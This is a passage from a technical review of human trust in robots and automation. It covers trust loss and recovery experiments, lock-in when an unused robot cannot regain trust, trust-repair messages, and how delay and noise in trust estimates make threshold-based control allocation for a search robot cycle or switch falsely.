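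Trust declined in both groups. People who had started with an aid no better than chance didn't regain trust even during the last 50 trials, when its advice was always right. Rittenberg and colleagues then ran 49 more people with an aid that started at 70% reliability. This time, trust rose with reliability before levelling off. They concluded that people have difficulty regaining trust once they have used a very unreliable system, and recommended that automation be about 70% reliable before people start using it.

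Participants may not have noticed that the aid had improved, because the colours were split 51 to 49 and they never learned the right answers. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, addressed this possibility by showing 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Trust still didn't follow reliability. The group that began with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, including at the end, when its advice had become worthless.

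That result fits poorly with the idea that people lose trust quickly. Judging by their self-reported trust, these participants held on to a good first impression of the aid as its performance declined over 250 trials, and others held on to a bad one as it improved.

In the experiment by Holland and colleagues, 80 people answered, saw the aid's advice, and could then change their answers. Their trust ratings stayed flat whether the aid's reliability was rising or falling. But when the aid disagreed with them, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The difference between the two groups' trends was significant, although neither trend was significant by itself.

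### Why the experiments disagree

The type of failure explains how far trust falls better than it explains whether trust returns. It strongly affected the ratings collected by Tabatabaei and colleagues, and had a smaller, less certain effect on the bets. But in the betting study, the score recovered after every type of failure, so failure types such as clumsy grippers and wrong objects can't explain why recovery was fast there and almost absent in the colour task.

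The choice of measure matters more. A bet on the robot's next attempt measures whether the person expects it to succeed at one familiar job. A rating of "trust" may also reflect first impressions and general attitudes to technology. Ratings and behaviour can agree closely. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, let people choose whether to follow a robot through a simulated maze, and found a correlation of 0.745 between choosing the robot and reporting trust in it. But those people were answering a question about the choice they had just made. In the colour task, people rated the aid in general, and their ratings diverged from their use of it.

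An operator's willingness to let a robot act is more like placing a bet or switching an answer than giving a general rating of trust. A robot that hands over control based on such ratings might therefore keep the operator at the joystick long after the operator had become willing to let the robot act.

Even so, the measure can't explain everything, because Rittenberg and colleagues used the same rating scale in both experiments and saw trust rise in one. The main difference was the aid's early record. This suggests that the length and severity of the bad experience matter most, and that operators recover more easily from one conspicuous failure among successes than from a hundred trials with a nearly useless aid. The evidence is thin because Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random.

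Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues, in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose a model that would produce this pattern, in which trust follows a hysteresis curve between distrust and a level of trust that suits the system's abilities. Each interaction moves trust according to whether the system met the person's expectations. Trust gains inertia the longer it stays at one end of the curve, so one failure after a long good record, or one success after a long bad one, changes it little. Viewers of three short videos would have had no time to build up this inertia, whereas users of the colour aid had plenty.

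The proposal is attractive, but Unrein and colleagues don't test it. Researchers could do so by exposing people to periods of poor robot performance of different lengths, followed by identical runs of successes, and comparing how quickly their trust recovered. If the model is right, lock-in would become harder to escape the longer it lasted. Cycling would be less affected, since trust would never stay at either extreme long enough to gain much inertia.

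### What slow recovery does to the loop

Unequal speeds of losing and regaining trust change how long each turn lasts in the search robot's loop, but not whether the loop cycles. In the cycling example, with thresholds at 0.50 and 0.60, each turn lasts 0.405 times the relevant time constant. If trust falls with a time constant of 30 s while the robot drives and recovers with one of 120 s while the operator drives, the robot drives for about 12 s at a time and the operator for about 49 s. The robot therefore drives 20% of the time, compared with 50% when the time constants are equal, even though the robot and the rule are the same.

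Substituting the three clusters' time constants gives an idea of how much people could differ:

| Case | Time constant for loss | Time constant for recovery | Robot's turn | Operator's turn | Share of time in autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speeds | 60 s | 60 s | 24 s | 24 s | 50% |
| Slow recovery | 30 s | 120 s | 12 s | 49 s | 20% |
| Ambivalent | 500 s | 330 s | 203 s | 134 s | 60% |
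| Pessimistic | 83 s | 330 s | 34 s | 134 s | 20% |
| Optimistic | 250 s | 34 s | 101 s | 14 s | 88% |

The pessimistic cluster has about the same one-to-four ratio as the invented 30 s and 120 s, and so the same 20% share, but its cycle takes nearly three minutes instead of one. Rounding in the published poles could put the ambivalent figure anywhere between 50% and 70%. All three rows rely on the invented trust targets and on the assumption that trust recovers during manual driving as it did while people watched robots perform well.

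Autonomy's share can fall because the operator regains trust slowly or because failures reduce trust by a larger amount, so a designer who saw it fall to 20% couldn't identify the cause from the share alone. For example, suppose both time constants were 60 s. If failures lowered the target for trust in autonomous mode from 0.30 to 0.10, the robot's turn would shrink from 24 s to 13 s and its share would fall to about 36%. To tell the two causes apart, the designer would need a record of trust within each turn as well as the times of the mode changes.

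In the lock-in case, an early scrape can permanently take control away from the robot, and this risk lasts longer when trust grows slowly. If a bad scrape lowers trust by 0.15, the robot will keep control only if trust has already reached 0.70. Starting from 0.60, trust takes 42 s to reach that level with a time constant of 60 s, and 83 s with a time constant of 120 s.

Sudden losses of trust also alter the cycle. A scrape that lowered trust by 0.15 just after the robot resumed control would take it from 0.60 to 0.45, which is below the lower threshold. With a recovery time constant of 120 s, the operator would then have to drive for 67 s instead of 49 s before the robot could resume control.

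## Why an unused robot may never regain trust

An operator who regains trust slowly will still regain it if the robot keeps driving well while they watch. In the lock-in case, the operator takes over the joystick after one failure and, while driving, gets no evidence of whether the robot would fail again.

### How the trap closes

Suppose dust covers one of the search robot's range sensors, and the robot scrapes a door frame. Operator trust falls below the threshold, and the operator starts to drive. A few minutes later, a colleague wipes the sensor clean. The robot could now get through the next doorway without trouble, but the operator sees only the results of their own driving, so trust stays low and the allocation rule keeps selecting manual mode.

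Trusting the robot too much would probably be a shorter-lived mistake than trusting it too little, because the operator would let it drive and the next scrape would reveal the problem. If people avoid whatever they think poorly of, they correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will stay off cold ones too.

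The effect doesn't require complete avoidance. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses a learner who tries an option less often after a bad start. In one example, the results vary randomly around a true average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above 0, but only once more if they averaged below 0. Ten further results dilute a first average of +1 to about +0.17, whereas one further result dilutes a first average of −1 only to about −0.67. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below 0.

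The general formula is

average error = −σ × √k × (h − l) / (√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h))

where k is the number of first tries, h and l are the numbers of further tries after a good and a bad start, and σ is the standard deviation of the results. If the learner gives up completely after a bad start (l = 0), the error in the example grows from −0.141 to −0.235. It also grows with σ, so an erratic robot will suffer more from early bad luck than a steady one with the same average performance.

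The learner in these calculations averages the results, giving failures no extra weight. Denrell also considers learners who apply Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs using new evidence. Their beliefs are right on average, but if the results and prior beliefs are normally distributed, most end up too low, while a minority end up too high by a wider margin. Lock-in can therefore happen even to operators who weigh successes and failures equally, and the larger effect of failures on trust makes it more likely.

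Distrust can also spread beyond the task that caused it. Muir and Moray's *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) found that any sign of incompetence in a simulated plant's automation reduced trust, even when the incompetence did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. An operator who has seen the robot scrape a doorway may therefore stop trusting it to steer through corridors, which uses the same software, but still trust its gas detector.

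The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that people with low trust stop using the robot. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and found that the correlation between them across people was quite low on average. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, people whose estimated trust was low still sent the robot out alone about half the time, so it could still regain their trust. The robot succeeded on 75% of its deliveries, and each success had an estimated 21% chance of turning low trust into high trust. At those rates, trust would recover after about 13 deliveries on average.

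After a manual delivery, by contrast, the estimated chance of trust recovering was zero, so the model would never have left the low-trust state if software had imposed manual control whenever trust was low. A rule that assigns control strictly by trust can therefore keep a robot out of use even when people choosing for themselves would have tried it again.

### Gao and Lee's model of the operator's choice

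Gao and Lee built a model in which what operators can observe depends on the mode they choose. It starts with the operator's belief in the automation's capability. At each step, this belief changes in one of two ways:

if the operator can observe the automation: new belief = old belief + (true capability − old belief) / b₁

if the operator can't observe it: new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) / b₀

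The constant b₁ describes the interface. When b₁ is 1, the operator sees the robot's true capability at once, and when it is 100, they barely notice a gradual change. The constant b₀ sets how slowly the operator's belief about that capability returns to its starting point when they can't observe it.

Trust follows belief with some inertia:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × belief + random noise

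In the same way, self-confidence follows the operator's belief in their own manual capability. Preference is trust minus self-confidence. The operator switches to automatic control when preference rises above a threshold θ and to manual control when it falls below −θ.

Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe at all times from automation they can observe only in use. An air traffic controller can see how well the radar is working even while ignoring its information, whereas a photocopier's automatic sorter can be observed only when someone uses it. A robot's steering belongs mostly to the second type, although a robot that displays its intended route while the operator drives is somewhat closer to the first.

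Gao and Lee simulated operators who could observe the automation at all times and operators who could observe it only while using it. The automation was better than manual control when it worked and worse when it was faulty. During the fault, both groups used the automation to the same extent. After it returned to normal, many operators in both groups initially stayed with manual control because trust has inertia. But those who could always observe the automation noticed the recovery sooner and were more likely to use it again.

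An invented example illustrates how large the difference can be. Suppose an operator's self-confidence stays at 0.60 and the threshold is 0.20, so trust must exceed 0.80 before the operator hands over control. A fault has lowered both belief and trust to 0.20, and a repair then restores the robot's capability to 1. The example takes its other constants from Gao and Lee (b₁ = 2, b₀ = 50 and s = 0.5) and omits the random noise.

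| What the operator can observe | Initial belief | Steps until the operator hands over control |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's capability at all times | any | 4 |
| Robot's capability only in use | 0.90 | 98 |
| Robot's capability only in use | 0.70 | never |

The repair does not affect the last two results. The operator with an initial belief of 0.90 would have handed over control after 98 steps even if the robot had still been broken, and the operator with an initial belief of 0.70 would have refused to hand over control however well the robot worked.

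Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain some conflicting findings. In Lee and Moray's experiment, where people could judge the automatic pump control only by using it, trust did not fully recover after a faulty pump improved. Other researchers found that people returned to automation as soon as it recovered. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in many other ways.

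### What the pasteurisation data support

The data came from the 24 operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant. After training, they ran the plant for two more days. Each day had six fault-free trials, then ten in which either the automatic or the manual control had faults of increasing size. Half the operators faced the faults in the automatic control first. Some heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, while others heard meaningless noise.

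Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of these trials and compared how the simulated and real operators divided their time between the two modes. The model explained 74% to 79% of the variance in each of the four combinations of sound and fault order. These are good fits, though Gao and Lee had chosen some of the constants partly from the same data.

The operators' switching threshold contributed most to the fit. A threshold of 1.9 standard deviations of the noise in preference matched the data well, whereas a threshold of zero produced frequent swapping and one of five standard deviations made the first choice permanent. The multiple of 1.9 is more reliable than the printed value of 0.27, because the printed noise variance of 0.1 would make the threshold about 0.85. Inertia mattered much less, since removing it from the best-fitting combination lowered the explained variance only from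 79% to 77%.

A threshold of this size makes a lock-in hard to end by chance. By Gao and Lee's equations, noise alone would push the preference of an operator with equal trust and self-confidence above the upper threshold on about 5% of steps, so that operator would soon try the automation. For an operator whose average preference is at the lower threshold, noise would do this on only about 0.05% of steps, or one in 2,000.

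The data don't test lock-in, because even operators who had switched to manual control observed the automation again when the next trial began. The slower recovery when people can observe the automation only by using it comes from the simulation alone.

There is also some evidence that observing the automation isn't enough to restore trust. In the colour task, people who had started with a useless aid saw its advice on every trial and still didn't regain trust. In a blog post about the experiment, *most people dont trust automation and it gets worse*, the laboratory suggests that participants soon stopped checking the advice and so missed the improvement. That can't be the whole explanation, because Holland and Neyedli found a similar result when participants received feedback after every trial.

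Direct evidence that people start ignoring a system's advice after an error is weak. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied how people revise their judgements of images after seeing an AI system's recommendation. After a recommendation that contradicted something they were almost sure of, participants revised their judgement on the next image in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Adjusting for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations shrank the gap to less than one percentage point, and it was no longer statistically significant.

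### When constant use hides a loss of skill

Manual control has a similar trap, and Gao and Lee's model contains part of it. Operators can observe their own manual skill only when they use it. If the robot always drives, their belief in that skill drifts back to its initial value, whatever has happened to the skill itself. An operator who was a confident driver in training may still feel confident a year later, despite having hardly driven since. Another may start out too unsure to ever take over, and so never learn that they are able to drive the robot.

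The evidence for hidden skill loss comes mostly from office work and education. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes a study in which students with access to generative AI did better than their peers during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it, so the loss was not visible in their practice results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that continued use of AI agents erodes the knowledge people need to oversee them and to take over when they fail. Steering a tracked robot is a different kind of skill from writing or solving equations and may fade at a different rate.

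Operators can also come to check the robot less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Less checking weakens the natural protection against overtrust, because a scrape corrects an operator's high opinion of the robot only if the operator is looking at the screen when it happens.

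The remedy is to use the neglected mode from time to time. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), ten minutes of monitoring the engines by hand made people substantially better at detecting later failures of the automatic monitor. A search team could likewise have the operator drive for a few minutes every hour, preferably where mistakes would do little harm. If autonomy is the neglected mode, the robot needs similar short periods of driving itself.

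### Supervised trial periods

The most direct exit from lock-in is to let the robot drive for a while even though trust is below the threshold. In the lock-in example, trust has settled at 0.30 and its target in autonomous mode is 0.80. If the robot needs a trust level of 0.60 to keep the steering afterwards, the trial must last

60 × ln((0.80 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.60)) = 55 s

and the robot must drive well throughout. With a time constant of 330 s, which Williams and colleagues' figures imply for trust gains in most of their participants, it would take about five minutes.

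Several short trials may not raise trust as much as one long one. After the robot drives well for 30 s, trust has risen to just under 0.50. If the operator then drives for a minute, trust falls back to 0.37, and the next trial has to repeat most of the first one's gain. If 30-second trials keep alternating with one minute of manual driving, trust peaks at about 0.55 and never reaches 0.60, no matter how many trials succeed.

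The trial also has to show the operator something they didn't already believe. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that success on a hard task turned low trust into high trust with probability 0.64, while success on an easy task never did. The 0.64 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.27, but the contrast makes sense because an operator who doubts that the robot can manage rubble learns little from watching it cross an empty lobby.

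Unfortunately, hard tasks are also where a distrustful supervisor is most likely to step in. In the same model, supervisors with low trust let the robot proceed with 43% of its attempts at these tasks, compared with 94% for those with high trust. Every interruption removes a chance for the robot to succeed. A trial period will probably work better if the operator agrees beforehand to intervene only to prevent damage.

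### Showing what the robot would have done

A safer option is to leave the operator in control and display the robot's plan alongside the camera feed. The operator could then see that the robot would have taken the same path through a doorway, or a better one.

An experiment on trust between people supports the idea. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They greatly underestimated how many would prove trustworthy. One group always learned how each stranger had behaved, a second learned it only after choosing to trust that person, and a third never learned it. The first group became less cynical than the other two.

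A robot's plan is weaker evidence than a stranger's actual decision. It shows which route the software would choose, but not whether the robot's tracks would slip on loose plaster. If the operator takes a different route, nobody finds out how the robot's choice would have ended. Displaying the plan should therefore help more when the operator distrusts the robot's judgement than when they distrust its handling.

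Even good evidence can fail to restore use. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people learn about AI systems from feedback, distinguishes three ways this can happen. People may not change their stated belief, may change it in the right direction but by too little, or may change it without relying on the system any more than before. A team testing a display that presents such evidence should therefore record both the operator's trust ratings and their choice of mode. If ratings rise but the operator keeps driving manually, a clearer display is unlikely to help.

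### Explanations, apologies and denials

The robot can also try to repair trust with words. In the delivery experiment, the robot gave one of four kinds of message after each failure. A short explanation named the cause, such as a mix-up of room numbers. A long one added a remedy, for example that a smudge on the cameras had confused the robot and that staff had since cleaned the lens. The third kind combined an apology with a promise, and the fourth denied that the robot was at fault. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* gives these estimates of what happened to trust after each type of event:

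| Last delivery | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Robot fails, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Robot fails, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Robot fails, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Robot fails, denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Operator delivers manually | 0.14 | 0 |

The messages that best preserved high trust did nothing to restore it. The long explanation restored trust most effectively, perhaps because it gave people a reason to expect better performance next time, but it worked only about half as well as a success. Denial preserved high trust best, but the researchers advise against using it when the robot was at fault.

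The differences between messages are uncertain because the estimates come from 16 people who made 60 deliveries each. Even if everyone had sent the robot every time, it would have failed about 240 times, or about 60 times per message if the four messages were equally common. The gap between 0.10 and 0.04 could depend on a few cases. Every failure also came with a message, so the experiment can't show whether any of the messages worked better than no message.

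A more basic problem with using the messages to end lock-in is that the robot gave them only after its own failures, and a robot that never drives has no failures to explain. To help a locked-out robot, the explanation would have to reach the operator during manual control. A good start would be to tell the operator that the sensor was dirty and is now clean, and ideally this would come from the colleague who cleaned it.

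### Asking for help before a likely failure

Preventing a loss of trust may be easier than repairing it. A robot that hands control to the operator at a difficult doorway, before it hits the frame, avoids the failure that would have made it lose the operator's trust. In Mangalindan and colleagues' experiment, the trust-aware robot never asked for help on easy tasks. On hard ones, it asked whenever it estimated the probability that the supervisor's trust was high at about 0.73 or less.

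The policy keeps the robot from staying idle permanently, because its estimate of the probability that trust is high rises a little each time it asks for help on a hard task. Each such request is assumed to turn low trust into high trust with a probability of 0.13. Suppose the robot is certain that trust is high and then fails on a hard task. Its estimate drops to 0.67. It asks for help on the next two hard tasks, which raises the estimate to 0.75, and then tries again alone. After a failure on an easy task, which damages trust more, it would ask for help about seven times before trying again.

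However, the timer runs whether or not the supervisor's trust is recovering. The figure of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.17, so the true effect could be zero. The same model also gives low trust a 0.12 chance of becoming high after the robot fails on a hard task, which suggests that neither estimate is good evidence of a real effect. If requests don't repair trust, the robot will eventually make another attempt in front of a supervisor who still distrusts it and will probably interrupt.

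The policy worked well in practice. Eighteen people worked with both the trust-aware robot and one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other, and average trust afterwards was 50.7 and 44.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Since the other robot never asked for help, the comparison can't separate the benefit of tracking trust from that of asking on some hard tasks. By the model's estimate, 82% of supervisors in the earlier experiment had started with high trust. If the same was true here, the results mostly concern how to keep trust and provide little evidence about how to escape lock-in.

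### When the robot really is unreliable

Sometimes a robot performs too poorly to justify putting it back in control, even if doing so would restore trust. In the delivery experiment, a successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a manual delivery earned 30. With a success rate of 75%, the robot earned 12.5 points per delivery on average, less than half as much as manual control. It would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match manual control. Participants who kept the robot idle were therefore making the better choice for that part of their score, and would have lost points if they had trusted it again and used it.

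In other tasks too, people may do worse with an unreliable automated aid than with none. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work that puts the threshold at roughly 70–75% reliability. The delivery robot shows that the threshold depends on how serious a failure would be. It would be far higher than 87% for a search robot that could bring down a loose ceiling.

A short trial can't measure reliability well either. Suppose an update may have raised the delivery robot's success rate from 75% to 95%, and the operator lets it make five deliveries to find out. An improved robot has a 77% chance of completing all five, but an unimproved one still has a 24% chance, in which case the trial would restore trust in a robot that hadn't changed. Over the five deliveries, the operator would also lose about 88 points on average if the robot hadn't improved, and gain about 63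 if it had.

These odds depend heavily on whether there is reason to expect improvement. Denrell points out that it isn't sensible to keep trying an option that has already proved much worse than the alternatives. Trials at fixed intervals do that if neither the robot nor the building has changed. A trial is more likely to go well after someone has cleaned the sensor, updated the software or reached a part of the building with wider doors. The first attempt can take place where a scrape would do little harm.

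## Delay and noise in estimates of trust

So far, the search robot's trust estimate has been exact and up to date. Real estimates are delayed and noisy. The delay can make a threshold rule cycle between modes at a regular pace, and the noise can make it switch modes even when trust is constant.

### What the robot can measure

The most direct way to estimate trust is to ask the operator. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, had 80 people rate their trust after every 20-second trial of an on-screen search. An operator steering through rubble can't keep stopping to answer questions, and Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, consider repeated surveys impractical for real-time control. *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019)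 notes that even an earlier study with "real-time" measurements recorded trust only every 25 s. That would give about one reading per 24-second turn of the search robot's two-threshold cycle.

Xu used a quicker report, in which people supervising a simulated drone pressed a button every 5 to 10 s to show whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Several recalled pressing the wrong button by accident, so Xu's model includes a term for such mistakes.

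Interventions can be used to estimate trust without asking the operator questions. In the same study, trust ratings were much more closely related to how often people took over than to how often the robot failed. But people also take over for reasons other than low trust, such as to point the drone at a new target. In one participant's record from a later study, most interventions and button presses came from teaching the robot to follow each new target.

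Physiological signals can be recorded continuously without interrupting the operator. Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, recorded skin conductance, heart rate and eye movements while drivers in a simulator responded to eight requests to take over. The best of five machine-learning models predicted trust with an F1 score of 89.1%. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* (2019) found that gaze and skin conductance together predicted drivers' self-reported trust better than either did alone.

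Such results may not carry over to a search robot. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the meaning of physiological signals depends heavily on the task. An operator's pulse may jump because the robot scraped a door frame or because a ceiling creaked over a colleague's head.

### How estimators combine the evidence

Most estimators alternate between two steps. They predict how trust should have changed since the last update, then correct the prediction using new evidence.

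A Kalman filter does this with a weighted average:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance)

Suppose the predicted trust is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a new measurement is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The Kalman gain K is then 0.14, and the new estimate is 0.586. A rule that used the raw measurement would have switched to manual mode, but one that used the filtered estimate would not.

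Measurements of driver trust have included eye movements, time spent using the automation and performance on a side task, according to Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*. The standard filter assumes errors follow a bell curve, which suits a gaze measurement better than a yes-or-no event such as an intervention.

Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo handles both kinds of evidence. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that links probabilities from one moment to the next. It divides time into windows, usually 3 s long, and the trust scale into 300 levels, each with its own probability. In each window, it first shifts probability toward higher or lower trust levels according to how well the robot performed, then raises the probability of the levels that best explain what the supervisor did. The chance of an intervention depends on trust, the latest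 change in trust, the supervisor's general tendency to intervene, and whether there was an outside reason such as a new target.

Xu fitted the model to each person separately. For one supervisor, each window of good performance raised predicted trust by 0.0064, the first window of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further window of failure lowered it by 0.0089. At those rates, the robot would have to fail for 18 s for its performance alone to lower predicted trust from 0.60 to below 0.55. An intervention could lower it sooner.

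Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 people by training it on their first five sessions and using it to predict their trust ratings in the next five. The root-mean-square error was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.14 in the later study of 46 people. Participants gave these ratings only in the pauses between sessions, so these errors don't measure how well the estimate followed trust from one window to the next. The button presses offer a partial check, and in the later study OPTIMo's predictions of which of the three buttons people would press were correct 58% of the time.

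To train the model, Xu used "smoothed" estimates of trust, reconstructed afterwards from events both before and after each moment. A robot in the field can use only past events, so its live estimate will respond later than a smoothed plot of the same session might suggest.

Like Mangalindan and colleagues' software, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) treats trust as a hidden state and uses an estimate of it to choose the robot's actions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* divides trust into seven levels. Its robot clears plastic bottles first and reaches for the wine glass only once estimated trust is high enough.

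Akash and colleagues model trust and workload at two levels each. In their experiment, a robot surveyed buildings for gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour. The model infers trust from whether the person follows the recommendation and workload from how long they take to decide, so it can update only once per building. A search took 3 s in light armour and 7 s in heavy armour, but anyone who met gunmen while wearing light armour lost another 20 s. The longest wait for new evidence therefore came just after the robot's most harmful kind of mistake, when trust was probably changing fastest.

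The correction step uses Bayes' rule. In Mangalindan and colleagues' figures for hard tasks, supervisors allowed 94% of attempts when trust was high and 43% when it was low. If the robot initially estimates a 70% probability that trust is high, one interruption lowers that probability to 20%, while one uninterrupted attempt raises it only to 84%.

In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) used a related model with three hidden levels of trust. It updated once per task as 245 people accepted or rejected an AI system's guesses about strangers' incomes. The model predicted these choices better than several alternatives, which makes it a good model of reliance, but its hidden levels could reflect something other than trust.

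Recent work on automated driving updates its estimates of trust faster. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) modelled trust, perceived risk and workload once per second as 16 people drove through a simulated city with construction zones. The model gives each driver their own threshold for each of the three, so at a trust level of 0.6, one driver may be about to engage the automation and another may have engaged it long ago.

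The typical error in trust averaged about 0.05 for the seven drivers the model fitted best. When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to the first half of each drive and tested it on the second half, the average rose to about 0.11. The higher figure better indicates how a robot would perform with a new operator.

Each second, their 2026 estimator keeps the whole range of trust levels compatible with the driver's behaviour and earlier ratings, without assuming any particular distribution of errors. For 11 drivers, this range agreed with at least 75% of their later ratings, though each driver gave only a few. The range was very narrow for some drivers, but for others it covered more than a third of all possible values, and a wider range makes agreement easier.

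Jeevanandam and Jain also used the estimator to predict whether drivers would be using the automation a minute later. It scored 0.82 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A particle filter, which tracks 1,000 weighted guesses at once, scored 0.76. Scores varied widely between drivers, so the estimator's advantage may not be reliable.

Each update took less than 0.07 s on an ordinary desktop computer, so the delay comes mainly from how slowly evidence arrives. In the 2025 study, one driver gave seven ratings in about five minutes, and between ratings the software received data only on whether the automation was on and whether there was a construction zone.

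### How delay makes the loop cycle

Suppose the rule in the cycling example (trust targets of 0.30 and 0.80, time constant of 60 s) uses a single threshold of 0.55, and the trust estimate is perfectly accurate but 15 s old.

While the robot drives, trust falls. When it reaches 0.55, the estimate still shows the higher value from 15 s earlier, so the robot keeps driving. By the time the rule selects manual mode, trust has fallen to

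0.30 + 0.25 × e^(−15/60) = 0.49

Trust starts to rise as soon as the operator takes over, and it passes 0.55 after 12 s. The estimate lags by 15 s, so trust has reached 0.61 by the time the robot takes the steering back. Trust then falls again. The operator and the robot each steer for 27 s at a time, so the full cycle takes 54 s.

For any delay D in this example, the length of a turn is

D + 60 × ln(2 − e^(−D/60))

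When the delay is short, half a cycle lasts about twice the delay, so a full cycle lasts about four times the delay. With no delay, the formula gives a cycle length of zero, which corresponds to chatter, or arbitrarily fast switching.

The time constant has little effect on the period. With the 330 s time constant from Williams and colleagues' switched trust model, a 15 s delay would still produce a cycle of about 59 s, but trust would move only between 0.54 and 0.56. An experimenter who asked for trust ratings would probably see no change, even though control switched between the operator and the robot about every 30 s.

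In a record of trust alone, this cycle would look the same as one from a rule with two thresholds, at 0.49 and 0.61. The difference appears in the software's log, where the mode always changes at an estimate of 0.55 if the cause is delay, but at two different estimates if the designer built in two thresholds.

Delay can sometimes prevent lock-in. In the lock-in example, an early scrape lowered trust from 0.60 to 0.54, and the robot permanently lost control of the steering. With an estimate that is 15 s old, the robot keeps driving after the scrape, and if it drives well, trust recovers to nearly 0.60. When the old reading of 0.54 arrives, the rule gives the operator control, but newer readings from the recovery reverse the decision about 2 s later. The same delay would also leave the robot in control for 15 s if it were about to hit something else.

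### How noise causes false switches

Now suppose the estimate is current but noisy. The robot takes a reading every 2 s, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. True trust is steady at 0.60, so the robot should keep control of the steering.

The threshold of 0.55 is one standard deviation below true trust. If the errors are normally distributed, about 16% of readings will fall below it. Some of these false readings are consecutive, so they cause about four interruptions a minute, most lasting 2 s. An operator can't do anything useful with the steering in that time, and may well trust the robot less for handing it over without a reason.

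A threshold of 0.50 is two standard deviations below true trust, so only about 2% of readings will fall below it. That still causes about two interruptions every three minutes, and the robot will keep driving when true trust has dropped to 0.52. Designers often respond by adding hysteresis.

The standard deviation of 0.05 is probably too low. If the errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.11, the average error in the second half of the simulated drives, about 32% of readings would fall below 0.55 and 18% below 0.50.

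### What averaging costs

The usual way to reduce noise is to average several readings. Averaging n independent readings divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. But the average includes old readings, so it lags by (n − 1)/2 sampling intervals when trust is changing steadily. With readings 2 s apart, the lag is n − 1 seconds.

| Readings averaged | False readings when trust is 0.60 | Added delay | Range of trust in the cycling example | Period of the cycle |
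|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | none | close to 0.55 | chatter |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3 s | 0.54 to 0.56 | 12 s |
| 9 | 0.13% | 8 s | 0.52 to 0.58 | 30 s |
| 16 | 0.003% | 15 s | 0.49 to 0.61 | 54 s |

The last two columns are approximate because they leave out noise and the wait for the next reading. Averaging 16 readings almost eliminates false switches but introduces the 15 s delay from the earlier example. The mode changes less often than it would with chatter, which an operator may prefer, but the robot keeps driving until trust is well below the level at which the designer wanted it to stop.

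A Kalman filter has the same trade-off. Suppose a bad scrape suddenly lowers trust from 0.60 to 0.50. The low gain that limited the effect of a single noisy reading of 0.50 now slows the response to a series of correct ones. If the gain K stays at 0.14 and the filter predicts no change in trust, the estimate takes five readings, or about 10 s, to fall below 0.55.

Xu's results show some of this trade-off. Lengthening OPTIMo's window from 3 s to 150 s reduced the typical error from 0.16 to 0.12. Xu attributes the gain to having ratings in a larger share of the windows, so noise reduction may not be the whole explanation. A 150 s window would also be too long to control the loop in the example, because it would span nearly three full cycles.

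Better predictions can reduce the delay without increasing the noise. If the search robot detects contact with a door frame, its software can lower the predicted trust immediately instead of waiting for the operator to react. This works only if the prediction is right. An operator who was looking at the map and missed the contact will trust the robot as much as before.

Averaging also does not remove persistent errors. If the software consistently underestimates one operator's trust by 0.10, the average of 16 readings will vary less than a single reading but will still be about 0.10 too low. Persistent errors probably explain part of the higher error on the second halves of the drives, because a model that has learned the wrong response to construction zones will be wrong in the same way at every zone.

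### When the allocation rule shapes the evidence

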